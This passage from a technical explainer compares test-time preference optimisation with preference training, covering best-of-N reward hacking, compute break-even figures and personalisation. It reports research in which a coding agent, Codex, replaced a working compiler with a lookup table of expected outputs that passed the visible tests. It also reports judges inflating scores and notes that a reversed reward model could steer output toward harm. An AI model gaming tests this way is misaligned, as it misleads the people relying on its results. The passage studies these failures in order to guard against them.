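To analyse best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues rank all possible answers by reward score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile has the density $N u^{N-1}$, so its average true reward is

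$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r_t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As $N$ grows, almost all the weight moves to the top of the ranking. What happens in the end therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring answers get better or worse as the score rises further. They distinguish four cases:

| True quality near the bottom of the ranking | True quality near the top | Effect of sampling more answers |
|---|---|---|
| rises with the score | rises with the score | quality keeps improving |
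| rises with the score | falls as the score rises | quality improves, then declines |
| falls as the score rises | rises with the score | quality declines, then improves |
| falls as the score rises | falls as the score rises | quality keeps declining |

The second case is reward hacking. It is inevitable only if the reward model puts the very highest-scoring answers in the wrong order, although Khalaf and colleagues call it inevitable.

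In their toy example, an answer's true quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, where $u$ is its reward-score percentile written as a fraction. Quality therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls as the score rises further. If the highest-scoring of $N$ answers is chosen, its average quality is proportional to $N/\big((N+12)(N+13)\big)$. This average peaks at 12 or 13 answers, is still within 1% of the peak at 15, and is 43% below it at 60.

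They also claim to prove that $f(N)$ can change direction at most once, which appears to be too strong. For example, $r_t(u) = u - u^{10} + u^{100}$ meets their conditions, but $f(N)$ then rises to 0.55 at four answers, falls to 0.45 at about 26 and climbs back to 0.92 by 1,000. The conclusion about very large $N$ doesn't depend on this claim, but a program that looks for a single peak could stop at the wrong one.

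Their remedy, HedgeTune, is a program that looks for that peak. It needs a sample of answers that have both a reward score and a more trustworthy rating, for instance from a stronger model that is too expensive to use on every query. It then finds the $N$ at which the slope of $f$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-N, which picks answer $i$ at random with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward score. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-N, and a $\lambda$ of zero makes every answer equally likely. Values in between reduce the damage when one answer's score is far too high.

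Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a small Pythia model from 2023. They reversed the reward model's ranking of the best answers. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, tuned soft selection raised the expected true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at about 50 samples.

In a more realistic test, they trained reward models with only 44 million weights on preferences from a larger reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. For some of the small models, true quality rose and then fell as $N$ grew. In those cases, tuned selection reached the peak quality and avoided the later decline. When a small model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was to ignore them.

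TPO's reward models have about 8 billion weights, so they may tolerate much more searching. A user could still do the same by rating TPO's answers at several widths and depths and keeping the best setting. This would take more ratings than tuning $N$ alone, because TPO has two settings and no simple formula for how they affect the answers.

### How far from the base model does the search go?

One can calculate the KL divergence, the measure of drift that RLHF penalises, for best-of-N too. It follows from the density $N u^{N-1}$:

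$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The formula gives about 1.8 nats for 15 answers, 3.1 for 60 and 3.8 for 120. Quadrupling the answers from 15 to 60 adds only 1.3 nats. By this measure, best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers only a little, and it can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as before.

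Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, the program can always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the program draws more samples. The bound is usually close to exact for long answers, because the model rarely writes the same text twice.

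The bound doesn't cover TPO, because it assumes $N$ independent answers from the same distribution, and only TPO's first batch fits that assumption. The policy model writes the later answers from a prompt that also contains revision instructions, so an answer that was very rare before can become common.

For example, suppose that one ordinary answer in 1,000 gives a named example for every way of getting water in the desert. Best-of-15 can raise that share to at most 1.5%. If revision instructions raise it to 50%, the divergence is at least

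$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.8 \text{ nats},$$

which is already well above the limit of 1.8 for 15 independent answers, and this counts only one feature of the text. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of TPO's actual divergence.

A large divergence is risky because the reward model may have to score kinds of answers that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors may be larger. But divergence isn't bad in itself, since a much better answer may also be one that the language model would rarely write.

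Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect this danger to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality, $\Delta$, can't exceed

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among ordinary answers, $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to the query.

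With ten relevant comparisons ($pM = 10$), the limit set by the data is about 2.5 standard deviations. Doubling it would take about 97,000. Once $K$ is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the base model gives the reward model's errors more influence without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern by treating a 70-billion-weight reward model as the truth and training smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on up to 300,000 of its preferences. The square-root-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The formula may not limit TPO in the same way, because it assumes that all information about quality comes from the comparisons. TPO's policy model has other information about quality, which it can use in its critiques.

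### What happened when people rated the rewrites

The closest human test of a loop like TPO is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). A language model revised college application essays, and a second copy of the same model judged them. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, and the first model rewrote the essay in response. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 (a version from November 2023) and GPT-4, both now old models.

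They revised each of 23 human-written essays for five rounds. The author and the judge could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of revisions per model.

To measure true quality, Pan and colleagues hired 23 raters with a background in the humanities. Three of them scored each essay, using the same rubric as the judge. No rater saw two essays from the same series, so none could reward an essay just for improving on an earlier one.

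The GPT-3.5 judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the human raters'. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after the first round or fell in later ones.

One series of rewrites shows what the judge rewarded. The original essay is about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. GPT-3.5's first rewrite mostly paraphrases it, yet the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second rewrite changes "heavy rain" to "torrential rain" and adds two sentences at the end spelling out the lesson about leadership, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third rewrite is identical to the second, but the judge scored it two points lower for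 detail, so the scores were also rather noisy.

With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. This suggests that stronger models are less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge saw. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both copies saw the same number of rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers, though with only 23 essays per combination, the study could have missed a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

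They also had GPT-3.5 score every essay without being given any history, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. TPO's reward model also scores each answer without access to earlier drafts or critiques, and it is a different model from the one that writes the answers. The shared history that inflated the judge's scores therefore can't inflate TPO's.

That is only partly reassuring, because the judge without a history had no influence on the essays, whereas TPO's reward model selects the pair for every critique and the final answer. A score can become less accurate once the search uses it to select answers. TPO also chooses its final answer from 15 candidates, while Pan and colleagues' loop wrote one essay per round, so TPO has more chances to find an overrated answer. However, TPO keeps its earlier answers and can return one of them if the rewrites are worse and the reward model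 scores them lower.

The policy model has a more direct role in the experiment because it writes both the critique and the rewrite. It can recommend more vivid wording or an explicit moral in the critique, then add it in the rewrite. If the reward model also gives higher scores to answers with these features, nothing in the loop will correct this.

### Errors in safety filters and test suites

Two studies from 2026 found related problems in systems where a mistake is easier to identify than in an essay.

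In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied systems that sample many answers, remove those that a safety filter flags, and return the highest-scoring one that remains. For each of 714 harmful prompts, they sampled up to 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They used Llama Guard 3 as the filter and a separate classifier to determine which answers were actually unsafe.

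With one answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 answers per prompt, ranked by a reward model called Beaver, the share rose to 13.4%. Ranking the same answers with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, reduced it to 6.8%.

The filter can't explain this difference, because it let through the same answers in both cases. With 256 answers, only 1.6% of prompts had no safe answer left. In the other failures, the reward model scored an unsafe answer higher than the safe ones available. This happened for 11.7% of prompts with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

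Wachi and colleagues also prove that low average error does not prevent best-of-N from returning unsafe answers. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer, best-of-N returns an unsafe answer with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this probability is 14% with 15 answers and 70% with 120.

Their results assume independent samples and so don't cover rewriting. They suggest that methods that steer the model towards high scores may amplify filter errors more strongly, but they didn't test this. Adding a safety filter to TPO doesn't remove the need to check how the reward model ranks the harmful answers that get through.

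The second study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), looked at programs that AI agents write and revise repeatedly. Each of its 30 tasks has visible tests, which the agent can use to guide its revisions, and hidden tests, which combine the same features in more realistic ways. The agents included Codex and Claude Code, running models from late 2025 and early 2026. They passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones.

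In the most striking case, Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. During the search, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line lookup table of the expected outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the lookup table because it had the higher score, and TPO's rule for choosing the best answer would also have selected it.

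Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together, which might be ordinary bad programming rather than a result of optimising for the tests. But searching for longer didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the gap widened.

TPO's policy model has less opportunity than these agents to exploit its scoring, because it never receives the scores. It would have to find a weakness in the reward model by chance, and the cache would then keep the answer that exploited it.

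### Which remedies are worth using?

The simplest remedy is to search less. Most of the gain in reward comes in the first two rounds, and in the essay experiment people saw little improvement after the first round. Generating fewer answers also makes it less likely that the search will find one whose reward score is too high for its quality.

Li and colleagues' results show no clear sign that TPO over-optimised the reward score at the settings they tried. Even with 120 answers, neither the SFT model's length-controlled win rate nor its mathematics score fell. A collapse in true quality would probably have lowered the mathematics score, but a decline in honesty or tone might not have appeared in any of their tests. Searching less also can't fix a reward model that ranks answers wrongly from the start.

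A second option is to **combine several reward models**. An answer that exploits one model's weakness may not fool the others. If $k$ reward models have errors of the same variance $\sigma_e^2$ and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

In the earlier example with normal errors, half of the winner's score was luck. Averaging the scores of four reward models reduces that share to 20% if their errors are independent, but only to 38% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Some correlation is likely, because reward models often share training data or a base model, as FsfairX and the Tulu reward model do.

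Combining reward models would be easy to add to TPO, which needs only a ranking. Different reward models use different scales, so the program should average an answer's ranks or standardised scores instead of its raw scores. Scoring 15 answers a second time takes little computation compared with writing them on a 70-billion-weight model. Khalaf and colleagues note that earlier attempts at combining reward models had varying success. If the program can run only one reward model, the choice can matter a great deal, as the comparison of Beaver with Skywork shows.

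The gap between TPO's raw and length-controlled win rates suggests that much of its apparent gain comes from longer answers. To counter this known bias, the program could apply a **length penalty**, subtracting a fixed amount per word from each answer's reward score before ranking. At 0.01 points per word, the desert rewrite would replace the original only if its reward score were about 1.75 points higher.

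The evidence on correcting for length is discouraging, although it comes from training methods such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. This is probably because optimisation then favours some other feature that is scored too highly. Users who want short answers may do better to ask for them in the prompt.

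An **independent judge** is more useful for detecting reward hacking than for preventing it. Another model could compare TPO's final answers with the best answers from the first batch, and the user could run fewer rounds if the final answers stopped winning. The judge should not help choose the answers, because selecting by its scores would also favour answers it overrates. If possible, it should come from a different model family than the reward model. For code, hidden tests can serve as the judge, but making the visible tests more thorough isn't always enough. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

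**Human spot checks** are the only one of these remedies that directly measures what people think of the answers. They should cover the answers that TPO returns, not ordinary output from the policy model, because the search concentrates the errors. In the medical example, the chance that ten answers include at least one invented study is 18% for random answers and 95% for winners from best-of-15. The person checking would have to look up the references to find it.

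Subtler changes in quality take more work to find. If people compare TPO's answers with first-batch answers blind, it takes about 400 queries to bring the margin of error down to 5 percentage points. For most uses, it would be sensible to check a few dozen final answers by hand for serious faults, then use the larger comparison to decide whether a second round is worthwhile. The ratings could also serve as the trusted scores that a method like HedgeTune needs.

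## When is it better than training preferences into the weights?

TPO suits preferences that change often, differ between users or apply to a few thousand queries at most, while training is better for preferences that stay the same over many queries. Li and colleagues present computation as a clear advantage for TPO, but they compare the computation needed for a full training run with that needed for a single query.

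### One payment or many

Li and colleagues estimate that training Llama-3.1-70B-DPO takes about 72,840 petaFLOPs, while TPO takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs per query, or 0.013% as much. Their paper gives the share as less than 0.01%, but their conference slides give the correct figure.

Training uses compute once, while TPO uses extra compute on every query, so TPO's total matches that of training after $72{,}840 / 9.3 \approx 7{,}800$ queries. A service with 100,000 queries a day reaches that number in under two hours, while one person asking 20 questions a day takes just over a year.

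Both estimates are plausible. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it processes, so one pass of a 70-billion-weight model over 4,096 tokens costs

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}096 \approx 0.57 \text{ petaFLOPs}.$$

TPO's 9.3 petaFLOPs equals about 16 such passes, which is reasonable for a loop that writes 19 texts. DPO needs about eight operations per weight per token, six to train the model and two to run the frozen reference model. For 64,000 examples of 2,048 tokens, this is about 73,400 petaFLOPs, very close to the published figure.

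The close match suggests that the figure leaves out the cost of making the training data. Li and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, or about 320,000 in all. At 1,024 tokens each, these would add some 46,000 petaFLOPs. A DPO model also has to write an answer to each query, so a fuller estimate of the break-even point is

$$n^* = \frac{C_{\text{training}}}{c_{\text{TPO}} - c_{\text{answer}}},$$

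where $C_{\text{training}}$ is the one-off cost and $c_{\text{TPO}}$ and $c_{\text{answer}}$ are the costs per query with the loop and without it. The result depends heavily on what one counts.

| What the comparison counts | One-off cost (petaFLOPs) | Extra cost per TPO query | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 72,840 | 9.3 | 7,800 |
| The DPO model's own answers too | 72,840 | 8.7 | 8,300 |
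| Sampling the training data as well | 118,700 | 8.7 | 13,600 |
| TPO at the large setting, without the sampling | 72,840 | 63 | 1,200 |
| 6,000 new human comparisons | 6,200 | 8.7 | 700 |

The last row is for a developer who has just collected 6,000 comparisons. DPO can learn from them directly, which takes about 6,800 petaFLOPs. TPO first needs a reward model, and training one with 8 billion weights takes about 600 petaFLOPs. The difference is enough compute for TPO to answer only about 700 queries.

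TPO's compute use adds up quickly in Li and colleagues' own tests. Their six test sets contain 3,455 prompts, so one run at the standard setting takes about 32,000 petaFLOPs, or 44% of the compute used for the DPO training. A run at the large setting takes about three times as much compute as that training, and the SFT model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on every measure only at the large setting.

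The TPO paper adds that TPO's advantage over Instruct models is greater still, because developers typically train these models on much more data. This is true for anyone who would have to do the training. But Meta has already trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and released its weights, so a user choosing between the two models pays nothing extra for that training.

### Waiting time and memory

TPO makes users wait longer because its stages run one after another, whereas a DPO model replies as fast as the model it started from if its answers are the same length. A count of operations doesn't measure this delay.

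Wang and colleagues timed TPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary answer took 8 seconds, two rounds of TPO took 90, and four rounds took 148. Even if better software made TPO five times faster, two rounds would still take 18 seconds, and the user can't see any text until the loop has chosen its final answer.

TPO isn't unusually slow for a test-time method. ARGS, which runs a reward model at every token, took 363 seconds in the same comparison. GenARM, which uses a reward model trained to score individual tokens, took 16 seconds, though on a more powerful processor.

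The reward model also needs memory. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight policy model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an 8-billion-weight reward model adds 16 gigabytes, or about 11%. If the policy model also has 8 billion weights, the reward model doubles the memory needed for weights. Wang and colleagues needed a second graphics card to run four rounds.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes scoring as a severe bottleneck when the reward model is a very large language model, since scoring $N$ answers takes $N$ full passes. In TPO, 15 passes through an 8-billion-weight reward model take about one petaFLOP, roughly a tenth of the loop's compute. A reward model as large as the 70-billion-weight policy model would use 8.6 petaFLOPs and nearly double the total.

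### What TPO still takes from training

TPO replaces only the last stage of preference training, which is normally reinforcement learning or DPO. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the policy model had already learned to follow instructions from example answers, and both reward models had learned from preference data. Someone still has to write those examples and collect that data.

Test-time preference optimisation avoids retraining the policy model, but a user with new preferences still needs a reward model that already reflects them, or enough comparisons to train one.

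Wang and colleagues tested whether TPO or training the model makes better use of the same comparisons. They used about 6,000 pairs of translations from Chinese to train a reward model for TPO and, separately, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself. The scores come from an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Into | Untrained | Fine-tuned on preferred translations | DPO | TPO, four rounds |
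|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.4 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 88.8 |
| Russian | 86.3 | 89.1 | 82.2 | 92.6 |
| German | 89.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 87.7 |

Training worked clearly better than TPO for English and German, but TPO worked better for Russian, where DPO made the translations worse. Simple fine-tuning beat the untrained model in all three languages.

Fine-tuning let the small model learn from better translations than its own, since GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had written about four in five of the preferred ones. TPO can't match this advantage because it uses those translations only to train the reward model and never gives them to the policy model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test-time method, which can only steer a model towards answers it is already able to produce.

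For general instructions, Li and colleagues trained their DPO model on its own answers, and the two methods gained about the same after adjusting for length. Training may therefore have its clearest advantage when the available examples are better than what the model can produce.

### Changing preferences and keeping them

Li and colleagues emphasise that an operator can switch reward models between queries. The switch is immediate only if the new reward model already exists. If it doesn't, the operator must first collect preference comparisons, which will probably take longer than training on them, whichever method the operator uses.

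The effect also lasts for only one query. If users always want examples in their answers, TPO has to add them through critique and revision each time, while training can build the preference into the weights once.

Training preferences into the weights has lasting effects, which is a drawback when the training goes wrong. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary reward model to train a model to tailor its answers to a user's profile. The model learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the reward much more than it improved the answer. Such a habit stays in the weights until further training removes it. TPO could select the same kind of note, but only while the operator uses that reward model.

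Developers usually want safety rules to have lasting effects. Preferences trained into the weights are present in every copy of the model, though further training can weaken them. With TPO, the preferences stop applying as soon as an operator turns off the loop to save time or money.

### Different preferences for different users

Training a separate copy of a large model for every user is impractical. In principle, TPO could personalise answers with only a separate reward model for each user. Research so far suggests that this is harder than it sounds, but the studies tested selection and steering, not TPO.

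In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a small 2025 model write up to 30 headlines, reviews or other texts in a user's style, then used a reward model to pick one. They measured quality by how closely the wording matched what the user had actually written. Their analysis gives the average quality of the selected text as

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality of a single text, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, $c$ is a constant and $\rho$ is the correlation between reward scores and true quality. Extra samples do not improve the result if $\rho$ is zero, and they make it worse if $\rho$ is negative.

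Always choosing the best of five to ten texts beat training a small set of add-on weights for each user, but real reward models fell well short of perfect selection. On academic paper titles, a reward model shared by all users had a negative correlation on 46% of queries, barely better than guessing. Reward models trained for individual users did better on average, but on product reviews they gave nearly constant scores for 25% of users.

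Zhang and He improved the results with a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, so that unreliable examples count for less in training. When choosing from 30 texts, it closed 51% to 84% of the gap to perfect selection, depending on the task. It did better than the per-user training on three of the five tasks. However, they chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, so the results may be worse for a new user.

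Such mistakes could do more harm in TPO than in plain selection, because later revisions would build on the worse answer.

One way to cope with short histories is to share most of the reward model between users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a user's reward as a weighted combination of $K$ shared reward functions,

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\, r_k(x,y),$$

where $w_{i,k}$ is the weight that user $i$ gives to function $k$. Training finds starting weights that adapt well to limited feedback. This would fit easily into TPO, since the program would only have to store $K$ numbers for each user.

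*T-POP* (2025) describes another approach, a system that learns from feedback while the user is working. It does this with a lightweight reward model, which steers the text as it is generated. The system took 23 seconds per query, compared with 11 for AMULET, an earlier method. At its reported speed of 0.18 seconds per token, it can generate only about 130 tokens, or roughly 100 words, in that time.

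Zhu and colleagues trained one model to read a user's profile in the prompt and adapt its answer, so personalisation doesn't always require separate weights or a separate reward model. Users can change their profile at any time, and the method adds no critique-and-revision loop. It works best for preferences that people can put into words, whereas a reward model can also learn from choices they find hard to explain.

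### Reading the process and controlling the reward

With TPO, an operator can look up the two answers that the loop compared, the critique, the revision instructions and the score of every rewrite. DPO leaves only changed weights, which nobody can read in this way.

The record shows what advice the policy model received, but the critique is only a guess at why the reward model scored one answer higher. Zhu and colleagues' reward model would make the ranking easier to check, because it writes a critique of each answer and scores helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately. An operator could then see, for instance, that an answer ranked higher because of its personalisation despite being less helpful, although the written reasons might still not be the real ones.

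TPO also gives control over preferences to whoever chooses the reward model. This could be a user who wants shorter answers or a company that wants every answer to recommend its products. Wang and colleagues warn that a malicious or biased reward signal could make their own method steer a model towards harmful, unfair or toxic content, and the same risk applies to TPO. Reversing the ranking of a reward model trained to prefer harmless answers would make the loop search for harmful ones.

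Preference training offers some protection, because a policy model that has learned to refuse may refuse in every answer, leaving the loop nothing harmful to select. An SFT model that relies on TPO for its preferences has less of this protection. Training can also be used for harm, but it requires access to the weights, while Mo and colleagues ran a loop similar to TPO's through a closed interface.

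A trained model is also easier to test, because a developer can test it before release and expect its copies to behave in the same way. With TPO, each new reward model changes the system somewhat, so tests with one reward model don't establish that the loop is safe with another. If every user had their own reward model, nobody could test them all thoroughly.

### Using both

Developers can combine the two methods, most simply by running TPO on a preference-trained model, though the user still has to wait for the critique and revision loop. Li and colleagues found that preference-trained models still gained from TPO. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a reason: a better-trained model writes better candidates and revises them more reliably, so the same amount of test-time computation improves the answers more.

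A second way to combine the two approaches is to train the model on answers improved by critique and revision, as Constitutional AI did in 2022. The model learns to write improved answers on its first attempt, so it can handle later queries without repeating those steps.

Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit for personalised answers. During training, the policy model answered a question, their 14-billion-weight reward model critiqued the answer based on the user's profile, and the policy model revised it. The reward model scored both versions, and reinforcement learning updated the policy model on a mixture of first answers and revisions.

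They tested the method on 300 questions with two Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o.

| Training | 7B model (%) | 14B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.5 | 43.5 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (PPO) | 53.1 | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with revised answers | 64.1 | 76.8 |

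(Zhu and colleagues' own table gives 61.6% for the 14B model with PPO, but the individual scores behind it average 65.2%, the figure they use in their text.)

Models trained with revised answers scored 11 to 12 points higher than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of this gain probably came from the reward model, since the new method replaced a single score with three scores and a critique. The gain is still large enough to suggest that training can give a model much of the benefit of revision.

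Kim and colleagues used DPO for the same purpose. Whenever a revision was better than the first answer, they trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the revision. They also kept training the critic so that it adapted to the improved model. The score on WritingBench rose from 72.33 to 76.72, a larger gain than with a trained critic that stayed fixed.

Nobody appears to have published a test of training a model on TPO's own final answers. Matching the scale of Li and colleagues' DPO run would mean running TPO on 64,000 prompts. That would take about 595,000 petaFLOPs, eight times as much compute as the training itself. The developer would recover the total compute only after about 77,000 queries, or about 7,200 if 6,000 prompts were used instead. The trained model would also learn the reward model's mistakes, including any bias towards long answers.

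### Which to choose

TPO makes the most sense for someone who has a reliable reward model, a capable policy model they can't easily train, and at most a few thousand queries. They also need to be able to wait a minute or more for an answer. A small team drafting documents overnight might meet these conditions.

Training is the better choice for a busy service with settled preferences, or for a chat assistant whose users expect a reply within seconds. It is also better for safety rules that should hold no matter who runs the model, and for tasks where the developer has examples from a stronger model or from skilled people.

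A developer who is still deciding which preferences to train could try them out with TPO first. Running TPO on 100 queries with each of five reward models would take about 4,650 petaFLOPs, or 6% of the compute used for the DPO run. People could compare the answers, and the developer could then train the model on the preferences that produced the best-liked ones.
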